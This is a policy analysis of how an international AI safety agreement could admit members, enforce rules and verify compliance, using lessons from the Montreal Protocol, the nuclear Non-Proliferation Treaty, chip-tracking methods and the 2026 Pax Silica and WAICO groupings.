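If latecomers could negotiate easier terms, every state would have a reason to wait. The Montreal Protocol prevented this by requiring each new party to immediately meet all the obligations that already applied to the original parties, with an exception for developing countries. It also prohibited reservations, by which a state exempts itself from particular rules. A rich country that waited could keep using ozone-depleting chemicals for a while, but it then had less time to adjust.

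The treaty gave existing members no vote on who could join. Any state became a party 90 days after it submitted its ratification. Vetoes would have slowed the treaty's growth. If each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of objecting to an applicant, perhaps over a border dispute, the applicant has about a 40% chance of being vetoed. Members of an AI agreement that share a fixed supply of chips would have another reason to object, because each new member would leave less for the rest.

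An AI club has a better reason to screen applicants, because a new member may leak or misuse the technology it receives. The club could have independent inspectors check whether applicants meet published conditions, such as being able to track their chips, and automatically admit those that do. If members insist on a vote, requiring only a two-thirds majority would at least stop any single member from blocking a rival.

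The Montreal Protocol also let its parties lift the trade ban for a non-member that complied fully and reported its data. A similar clause in an AI treaty could be useful for Taiwan, since it makes most of the world's advanced chips but most governments do not recognise it as a state. The Montreal clause covers only a "State not party", so the AI treaty would need broader wording.

A large club must also be able to tighten its rules without asking every member to ratify them again. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes how a two-thirds majority can tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covers. Six months later, the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. At first, the majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The 1990 London amendments replaced this condition with a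 requirement for majorities among both developed and developing countries. In practice, the parties have decided by consensus, and they turned a 50% cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 1996.

AI rules would need changing more often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites researchers who would revise limits on training compute as often as every couple of months, which is far too fast for states to ratify each change. But a state that accepts majority voting accepts rules it hasn't seen yet, and a great power may refuse to do that for its most important technology.

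### How the Montreal Protocol grew

Scientists first suggested in 1974 that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer. Governments began negotiating controls in 1981, and in September 1987 they agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by 1998. The negotiations focused on rich countries, which used most of the chemicals, and developing countries took little part.

The founders expected two provisions to bring in developing countries. The first restricted trade with outsiders. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from non-members. From 1993 a rich member's exports to non-members counted towards its own consumption limit, so a country with a limit of 100 tonnes that sold 10 to an outsider could use only 90 at home. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join. Members also agreed to stop importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to consider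 doing the same for goods made using them, such as electronics.

The second provision gave a ten-year grace period on each deadline to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year.

Neither provision was enough for the largest developing countries. According to DeSombre, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among developing countries that had joined by the time of the London negotiations. China and India could make the chemicals themselves, and they might have formed a separate trading bloc with other outsiders. Both made clear that they would join only in return for adequate funding.

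The parties therefore agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. Rich and developing countries each hold seven seats on its executive committee. The initial budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover China and India.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Protocol |
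| January 1989 | It takes effect with about 30 parties, nearly three times the minimum number |
| During 1989 | Twelve more states accede, including Singapore, Jordan, Malaysia and Fiji |
| January 1990 | Members must stop importing CFCs from non-members |
| 1990 | The London meeting agrees on the fund, and China joins soon afterwards |
| 1992 | South Korea and India join |
| 1997 | The treaty has 163 parties |
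| 1999 | It has 170 |

The $240 million for the first three years was only about 1% of the $21 billion that American officials expected US cuts to cost. A state that gave up a frontier AI industry would probably ask for far more.

The easier terms also let developing countries increase their use of the chemicals. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons (related chemicals for fighting fires) fell by 88% in the European Community but rose by 95% in China and 193% in India. This growth was legal, and even advantageous, because the treaty based developing countries' later limits on their consumption between 1995 and 1997, up to a cap. China also asked the fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. That request led the fund's committee to restrict payments for closing old plants while a country's production was still growing. The committee separately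 refused to pay for closing or converting any plant built after August 1995.

An AI club that pays states to hold back should likewise base payments and limits on the data centres that existed before negotiations began.

### Trade threats, cheap substitutes and national interest

Barrett thinks states joined the ozone treaty and complied with it mainly because of the trade restrictions, and that the threat of these restrictions was enough. The import ban did take effect in 1990, but as membership grew, there were fewer outsiders whose trade it could block.

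South Korea is the best evidence for this view. According to the OECD, the country raised its production of the chemicals from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adaptation to cost much more than the fund would pay. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992. The threat probably helped to persuade it, although a year later the parties dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs because detecting the traces would have cost far more than it was worth.

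The rival explanation is that countries joined simply because the treaty was in their interest. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States responded differently to the two treaties because of what its government thought each would cost and achieve. The Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously, but American opponents of Kyoto said it would seriously harm the economy. In a reply, Daniel Magraw objects that the comparison plays down the differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. Barrett concedes that conditions were unusually favourable for the ozone treaty. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements.

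Few cheap substitutes for CFCs existed in 1987, so they do not explain the founders' decision very well. The American manufacturer DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when it expected international controls. DeSombre reports that many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, so companies needed a guaranteed market before they would develop them. The treaty created that market, and in 1988 companies including DuPont announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses. Others followed in the early 1990s. States that joined later therefore faced lower costs, partly because the founders had gone first.

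The two explanations fit different states. National interest explains why the United States joined, since it had reason to act alone. The trade threat explains why South Korea and countries that had to import their CFCs joined. China and India, which could make their own, held out for money. The OECD says these influences cannot be separated exactly, but concludes that the fund brought in enough large states for the trade restrictions to make joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* similarly describes a tipping point, after which the market left to outsiders was too small to be attractive.

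An AI club would start from a weaker position than the CFC agreement did. Its founders may have less reason to act alone, and a company that stops training frontier models has no obvious replacement to sell. Chip controls also share the CFC ban's main weakness, because they put the least pressure on countries that can make their own chips.

### Whether the United States and China must both be founders

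*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Members would regulate every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models, would examine these models during development. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the government responsible would have to make sure the developer paused. Developers that satisfied the institutes could continue, so the treaty should be easier to accept than an outright ban.

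The paper reviews three incentives for signatories: a joint research laboratory, a share of AI resources and technology, and access to trade. It considers the last two the most promising, citing evidence that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. These two incentives mainly attract states that are not leaders in AI. A leading state might gain customers by sharing its technology, but that is a small reward for letting foreign governments help decide whether its developers may continue. Trade pressure is strongest if the United States and China already belong to the club.

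According to the same paper, the treaty would be effective only if both countries joined. An ordinary participation threshold does not guarantee that both will join. In the earlier example of ten states that all need one another, a treaty with a threshold of eight could take effect without two of them. The eight members would each give up 6 and get nothing in return.

A threshold based on shares of the world's AI computing power would be better, but it would have to be chosen carefully. Suppose one of the two countries had 60% of the total and the other 15%. A two-thirds threshold would give the first a veto, but the treaty could start without the second. To make both necessary, the threshold would have to be above 85%. Naming the two countries in the clause would be simpler.

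Naming them protects everyone else from pointless restraint, but it also lets either country delay the whole treaty. If each were 50% likely to ratify, independently of the other, the chance that both would do so is 25%. Founders can limit the damage by splitting the obligations and giving each part its own threshold:

| Obligation | When it should bind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious AI incidents | After a handful of states have joined | It is cheap and useful from the start |
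| Testing models before release | Once members form a large market | Developers could ignore a small one |
| Limiting or pausing frontier training | Once the United States and China have both joined | Either could undo the other's restraint |

The ozone negotiators split their work in a similar way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to general cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added specific controls two years later. Later amendments needed only 20 ratifications to take effect and bound only the states that ratified them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses the same approach for AI, with a broad framework convention first and protocols that add detailed duties later.

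The United States and China therefore don't both have to be among the first members, but both should help to write the limits on frontier training. The ozone treaty's founders had time to start without China and renegotiate later, because in 1986 China used only about an eighth as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as the United States. China's AI developers are already only months behind the American ones, so a club that fixed its terms without China could spend years renegotiating them, and it doesn't have that much time.

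### What middle powers could start without them

Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle powers" for economies that have no frontier developer but have enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to matter. They examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, as of 30 July 2026 in four areas that common entry terms might cover: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

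| What the jurisdiction has | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A definition of general-purpose AI, or of a type of it | 17 |
| Provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 |
| Provisions in all four areas | 11 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 |
| A definition that uses a capability threshold | 2 (the EU and South Korea) |
| A binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models | 1 (the EU) |

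These jurisdictions largely agree on what to regulate, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya, for example, have provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them, and South Africa has none at all. Most of the group would already meet entry terms that required policies in these areas. Only the EU and South Korea would meet terms that required a binding duty on developers to assess risks, and only the EU would meet terms that required a binding duty to evaluate models. The EU leads partly because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from its AI Act.

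The gap could narrow, because some governments are still writing their laws. Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil would require AI providers to assess risks. If a club published its entry terms soon, these countries could write compatible definitions and thresholds into their bills before passing them.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, discussed by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that middle powers can do much to constrain frontier developers. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and Washington treats control over American AI development as a strategic necessity. Leicht thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI. Another objection is that developers can give European customers full safety documents and everyone else the minimum, because they can still sell the same expensive model to both. This objection is weaker for rules that change the model, since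 maintaining a separate version for each market costs more. A club of middle powers would therefore have more influence abroad if it required safer models instead of more paperwork, provided its combined market was too valuable for developers to abandon.

Middle powers could begin with a common definition, a shared system for reporting incidents, and an agreement to accept one another's test results. They could also set up regional safety institutes for countries without the experts to run their own. They would still depend on others for the most thorough tests, because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country.

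Some middle powers also make things that both AI leaders need. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are home to most of the companies that control the chip supply chain, so a club that included them could offer or refuse something more valuable than access to its market. These countries are unlikely to use this leverage against Washington, because they rely on American technology and, in most cases, American military protection. But they could make chip tracking a condition of membership and have a working system ready for larger powers to join.

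Middle powers should leave the limits on frontier training to a later protocol that the United States and China would help to write. If middle powers set those limits alone, both countries might reject them, much as China and India rejected the first terms of the ozone agreement. Any fund that middle powers could afford would probably not persuade the United States or China to accept.

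## Stopping members from taking the benefit and breaking the rules

A state that has met a club's entry terms may still take the benefits and quietly break the rules. The club can deter this if

chance of detection × value of the benefits lost > gain from cheating

### How long a suspension must last

Suppose a member saves 6 by ignoring the rules for a year, the club has a 50% chance of catching it, and membership is worth 10 a year. If the club suspends cheats for one year, the expected loss is 50% × 10 = 5, so cheating pays. A two-year suspension raises the expected loss to 10, and cheating no longer pays. Longer suspensions can make up for weaker inspections:

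| Length of suspension | Loss if caught | Detection must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 | 60% |
| Two years | 20 | 30% |
| Three years | 30 | 20% |
| Five years | 50 | 12% |

The prospect of losing benefits in later years deters a government only if it cares about those years. A government that expects to win a decisive lead in AI within two years will give little weight to benefits it would lose in the fifth.

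The 10 is the value of membership minus what a state gives up by obeying the rules. If the benefits alone were instead worth 10 and obeying meant giving up 6, a suspended state that stopped obeying would lose only 4 a year, and even a three-year suspension would leave it no worse off for having cheated. A club could make suspension a stronger deterrent by readmitting only states that had kept to the rules while suspended.

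Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose that in each year of membership an honest state has a 10% chance of a wrongful two-year suspension. On average it will get benefits for ten years and then lose them for two, which lowers the value of joining from 10 a year to about 8.3. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest states now risk suspension too. Cheating raises that risk by only 40 percentage points, so the expected loss from cheating falls from 10 to at most 8. If the chance of a wrongful suspension were 25%, the expected loss would be at most 5, and a state would again gain more from cheating than it expected to lose. Doubling the suspension to four years would be a poor remedy, since at that error rate an honest member would spend half its time suspended.

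### Benefits that a member can take with it

A member that could leave with its chips or model weights, the danger O'Keefe raised, is also harder to deter, because suspension takes away only the benefits that the club can still stop. If 7 of the member's 10 a year in benefits comes from chips already in its own data centres, suspension takes away only 3 a year, and the club would have to suspend it for more than four years to deter cheating. The chips may also increase the gain from cheating, because the member can use them to race.

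The table ranks the main benefits from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| Benefit | What the club can stop | What the member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on a provider's servers | All further use, at once | Work it has already done |
| Rented computing power | All further use, once contracts allow | Models it has trained and copied out |
| Regular payments | The next instalment | Money it has received |
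| Access to members' markets | Future sales, once customs rules change | Past profits |
| Permission to buy chips | Future purchases | Installed chips, which fall behind over several years |
| Research findings | Future findings | Everything it has learned |
| Model weights | Later versions | A working model, permanently |

A club that wants to rely on suspension should draw most of its rewards from the top of this list, even though wary states will value those rewards less.

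### The nuclear exchange of restraint for technology

Civilian nuclear cooperation is the best evidence on what happens when the reward for restraint is itself a dangerous technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes the main channels for this help as agreements between governments, of which the United States has 25 covering 49 countries, and the IAEA's technical cooperation programme.

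Civilian nuclear help could also help a country build weapons, because reactors produce plutonium and training produces nuclear engineers. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation* with data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood.

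*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's programme by comparing countries year by year from 1972 to 2000, controlling for economic capacity, military disputes, nuclear-armed rivals and other influences. It counted each country's projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium exploration and reactor design. An increase from the average of 0.7 projects to 4.1 raised the predicted chance that a country had a weapons programme in a given year from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects raised the predicted chance by 12 percentage points.

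States that already want a bomb may ask for more help, so Brown and Kaplow checked whether the help came first. Fuel-cycle projects still predicted the start of a weapons programme three years later, though the statistical evidence was weaker. They did not predict whether a state would still be pursuing an existing programme three years later. Help probably encouraged some programmes, but some states sought help because they already had a programme. Once Brown and Kaplow included IAEA projects, the agreements between governments that Fuhrmann had studied no longer had a significant effect, at least in the shorter, later period they studied.

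Fuhrmann's article drew a published exchange, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Hymans (2011) argued that civilian cooperation may often hamper developing countries' capacity to build weapons. The most detailed challenge came from Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, who compared countries with and without nuclear power between 1954 and 2000:

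| Countries compared | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| Neither | 0.20% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but the difference shrank greatly once Miller accounted for countries' wealth and industry. Miller ran nine statistical models and found no effect clearly different from zero in any of them. By Miller's count, only 17 states have sought the bomb since 1954, so these tests could easily miss a moderate effect.

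The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than 20 of the countries that signed one on nuclear power never began building a power reactor. Brown and Kaplow counted projects that mostly passed on skills and knowledge. Miller counted power reactors, most of which run on imported fuel. A supplier can stop those reactors by cutting off the fuel, but it can't take back what a state's engineers have learned. The findings therefore fit the idea that help is more dangerous when the supplier can't withdraw it, though none of these studies tested that idea directly.

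### When the threat to cut off supplies worked

Miller argues that a nuclear power programme makes it riskier for a state to seek nuclear weapons, because other governments watch it more closely and it has more to lose. In the declassified American assessments Miller examined, intelligence agencies underestimated countries seeking weapons 15% of the time if they had a power programme and 52% of the time if they didn't. Declassified assessments may not be typical, but the gap is large. States seeking weapons also faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had a power programme and in 9% if they didn't.

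They were vulnerable to those sanctions because few countries make reactor fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. At a 1977 meeting, most Taiwanese officials said Taiwan had to accept American demands over its nuclear programme. Nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States also threatened to cut off South Korea's nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

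Fuel was only part of the reason, because both also relied on American military protection. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes a long-standing exchange in which the United States protects its partners and they renounce nuclear weapons. An AI club that offered only chips and models would have much less leverage over its members.

The threat of sanctions failed elsewhere. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy goals mattered more. South Africa's leaders believed sanctions would continue even if they gave up the bomb, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. A penalty gives a state no reason to stop cheating if the state expects the penalty to continue anyway.

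### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, while secretly building a reactor suited to making plutonium. Miller recounts that it did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The IAEA then concluded that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Meanwhile, according to Brown and Kaplow, the agency was giving North Korea technical help, including about $400,000 for two uranium prospecting projects between 1987 and 1994. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, keeping everything it had built and learned, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

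Late detection makes suspension much less effective. In the earlier example, a member that cheats for seven years before anyone notices has already saved 42, more than it would lose in a four-year suspension.

Iran's parliament has been considering withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty since September 2026, following military attacks on the country. Many lawmakers argued that staying in would "bring nothing but losses", according to *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026). The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) reported that one member of parliament thought Iran should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could do Iran further harm. On 23 November the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026) reported that the parliament was ready to pass an exit law quickly once Iran's leaders decided to leave.

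If a state has already suffered most of the available penalties, the threat of more will hardly restrain it. A club should therefore withdraw benefits in steps, so that a member that has broken some rules still has a reason to follow the rest. The club should also offer a clear way to regain the benefits.

### Benefits that never arrive

A member also has little to lose if the club never delivered what it promised. Maletta and colleagues report that developing states regularly accuse nuclear suppliers of using export controls to deny them technology that Article IV entitles them to. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporting states that agree on the guidelines for those controls, but it still sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Each passed with more support than the last.

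Suppliers answer that they already fund a good deal of peaceful cooperation and that common export rules make trade more predictable. The United States has argued that Article IV gives no unconditional right to technology, because a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aim of preventing proliferation. This safeguard is sensible, but it leaves the recipient unsure what it will get in return for its restraint. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, concludes that a similar exchange for AI will be credible only if access is "real, funded, and early".

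A club can give members plenty of help that adds little danger. In 2010 the IAEA spent about 18% of its project money on health and medicine and 14% on agriculture, but less than 6% on the fuel cycle, the category that Brown and Kaplow linked to weapons programmes. An AI club could give poorer members plenty of hosted medical and farming tools while being much more careful about sharing weights and large clusters. Some states would still feel cheated, because they want the sensitive technology.

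The IAEA's experience also suggests that the office that hands out benefits should not be the main judge of their safety. Former officials told Brown and Kaplow that before 2005 the agency's safeguards department reviewed technical projects only after they had gone ahead. Member governments also had little information with which to judge the projects. Between 1998 and 2006 the United States flagged 1,565 projects as possible proliferation risks, and for 97% of them the IAEA's description contained only a title. An AI club could avoid such late reviews by letting its inspectors block a transfer before it happens.

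### What inspectors could check in 2026

To enforce limits on AI training, a club would need to know where advanced chips are, who controls them and roughly what they are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 methods that could help. These are the most relevant:

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
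| Inspecting data centres and chip factories | Whether a site matches its owner's declaration | Usable now | Needs many staff and can't be continuous |
| Monitoring electricity use | Whether a large computing site exists | Usable now for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Chip registry | Who holds each advanced chip | Near-term, with no basic research needed | Misses chips made or sold in secret |
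| Checking a chip's location | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term, using software | A determined state might fake the signal |
| Meters on chips | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Off-switches and expiring licences | Nothing by themselves, but they can stop a chip | Needs research | Many states would reject foreign control |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to an encrypted challenge from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

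Expiring licences would change the ranking of benefits the most. Ansari describes a design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. The club could then withdraw the use of chips that a member already owned. But whoever controlled the licences could cripple another country's data centres, so the club would probably have to require several governments to agree before switching anything off. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

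Meters on chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. If work began in early 2026, they would reach that point between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may be spread across more companies by then, which would make it harder to put meters in every new chip. A club that started now would have to rely on inspections, electricity data, a registry and its members' intelligence services.

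These methods detect large violations much better than small ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a factory that makes chips with a built-in security processor. If inspectors examine one chip in every thousand and someone has tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those is 63%. With only 100 altered chips, it is about 10%. A secret programme to train frontier models would need many altered chips. Model weights, the hardest benefit to withdraw, are also among the hardest to guard, because smuggling them out of a secure system might need only one altered chip.

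Automated monitoring can produce many false accusations even when it is quite accurate. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when data centre operators cooperate. Suppose software this accurate checks 1,000 large computing jobs, ten of which are forbidden training runs. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs, but it would also flag about 50 of the 990 legitimate jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. A club could use such software to decide where to send inspectors, but it should not suspend a member based on an alarm alone.

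Members must also trust the equipment. China would be unlikely to accept a security chip designed only by American engineers, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, with every output passing through both. If the two disagreed, the device would lock. This would cost more, but neither side would have to trust the other's chip. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the IAEA's nuclear checks, because the club can then act on what inspectors find.

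### Whether a club would expel a powerful member

Detecting cheating won't deter members unless the club also punishes it. In the opening example, a 50% chance of detection and a two-year suspension gave an expected loss of 10. If the club carried out the suspension only half the time, the expected loss would fall to 5, less than the gain from cheating. To be deterred, members must believe that the club will punish detected cheating more than 60% of the time.

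That belief is reasonable for a small member that depends on the others, as Taiwan and South Korea did, but much less so for a member with a large market, an important chip factory or a useful army. The waivers for India and Pakistan show how readily a government sets a penalty aside when it needs the offender's help. Expulsion would also end the state's duty to admit inspectors, so the club would lose information about the state when it most needed it.

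A club could make it harder for members to ignore a serious breach by suspending the accused state automatically once independent inspectors confirm the breach. Only a large majority of the other members could vote to stop the suspension. Inspections would continue during the suspension, and the club would withhold new chips and access to hosted models before considering expulsion.

Before that point, it may help to let the accused return to compliance quietly. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) argues that states caught seeking nuclear weapons are more likely to comply if they can deny that they ever broke the rules, because their leaders then avoid a humiliating retreat. An AI club could first send a private notice with a short deadline. If it kept too much secret, though, other members might conclude that it never punishes anyone.

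These measures would do little to restrain the United States or China. The club could not take away chips that either country makes for itself, and expelling either would defeat the purpose of a halt to frontier AI. As with the fur seal treaty, a country that cheated would mainly lose the other's restraint. The threat of that loss works only if the other country discovers the breach in time to respond.

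Suppose a country needs 12 months of secret work to gain a decisive lead. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering the work each month, the country has a 28% chance of finishing undetected. If they have a 25% chance each month, that falls to about 3%. Longer suspensions can't make up for slow detection in this case, because a country that had won a decisive lead would have little reason to want its membership back.

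## Dealing with rival clubs and states that stay out

Exclusion and suspension are weaker threats if a state can join another club instead. Many states gained that choice in 2026, when the United States expanded Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

### What Pax Silica's members promise and receive

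Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Members say they will cooperate on supply chains and economic security, but the declaration doesn't bind them. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the benefit to members as access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects.

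Pax Silica's largest expansion came at a summit in Washington in late June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. Reports differ on the total number of members. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) put it at 22, while The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* named 21 members but gave the total as 24 in a photo caption. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan as a guest. Without Taiwan, Bean's count is 25, which matches the August figure in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by the think tank ITIF.

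Some of the confusion arises because the United States has asked governments to sign three different texts:

| Text | Signatories | What they agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, from December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains and economic security |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | A shared approach to expanding access to AI and encouraging its use |
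| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Coordinated protection of sensitive technology and AI infrastructure |

The 35 governments that signed the June statement committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly restriction.

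Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the seven founders and the three that had joined by February. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists five planned working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon after.

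Members have so far received more announcements than benefits:

| Project | What Washington announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | In March, an intention to provide $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains | No public record of how much Congress has approved or the State Department has spent |
| Pax Pass | Up to $50 million for a system to check and speed up AI-related cargo, starting in Panama | Applications closed on 20 August, with no confirmed award by 17 November |
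| Foundry School | A curriculum developed with Stanford University | Launched in June |
| Economic security zone in Kazakhstan | A joint plan to protect mineral supplies | Planned |

Bean puts the request for Pax Pass at $50 billion, which must be a mistake. The government's grant listing caps each award at $50 million, and Jewish Insider reported the same sum from the summit. Even the whole $250 million fund is small for a club of this size. Split equally among the other 24 signatories, it would give each about $10 million.

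### What the World AI Cooperation Organization offers

Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement to create WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of them to approve the agreement and that the organization was still preparing to become fully operational.

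WAICO's founding agreement commits it to promoting international cooperation and global governance, and to ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The article also mentions respect for the UN Charter and a commitment to extensive consultation, but no duty to test AI models or limit their training.

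China describes WAICO's main work as practical cooperation and building AI skills and capacity in the Global South. The most specific offer so far came at the Shanghai conference where WAICO was launched. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. That could matter to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would hardly persuade a state to give up an AI industry.

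### Whether either grouping works as a club

Neither grouping yet has all the features of an AI safety club:

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real member benefit? | Some investment contacts and training, with larger projects still to come | Promised training and help with building capacity |
| Do outsiders go without it? | Only in part | Apparently not, since the training places are for developing countries in general |
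| Must members follow an AI safety rule? | No | Safety is an aim, but no specific duty has emerged |

Access to American chips and models is the most valuable benefit Pax Silica could offer, and so far it does not depend on membership. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) notes that the declaration aims to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology and attaches no licence requirement. But Washington had already freed India from the diffusion rule's stricter treatment by repealing the rule in May 2025, nine months before India signed.

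Singapore helped to found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the US Commerce Department announced the rule that requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips there. Singapore's membership did not outweigh the risk that chips would be diverted to China. The licence requirement also covers Brazil and Indonesia, which belong to WAICO, but not Canada or Mexico, which Bean names as important countries missing from Pax Silica.

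Access to models has been no more secure. In June the Commerce Department cut off all foreign nationals, including those from Pax Silica countries, from Anthropic's two newest models. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance and that the coalition rested on that understanding. Bhandari had written in March that partners would want assurances that Washington wouldn't arbitrarily withdraw its technology, and the June order gave them good reason to ask.

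Some planned benefits would also reach outsiders. Bean reports that the second phase of Pax Pass includes Indonesia, which has not joined. Including Indonesia makes sense for trade because faster customs checks work better when more ports use them, but it also gives Indonesia one less reason to sign.

### Pax Silica as a base to build on

Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Bean accepts that it has produced few tangible results but considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Washington can make a separate deal with each partner about what that partner does best, such as refining minerals, packaging chips or running ports. Bean wanted to see firm investments, mineral purchase agreements or money from Congress by the group's first anniversary in December 2026.

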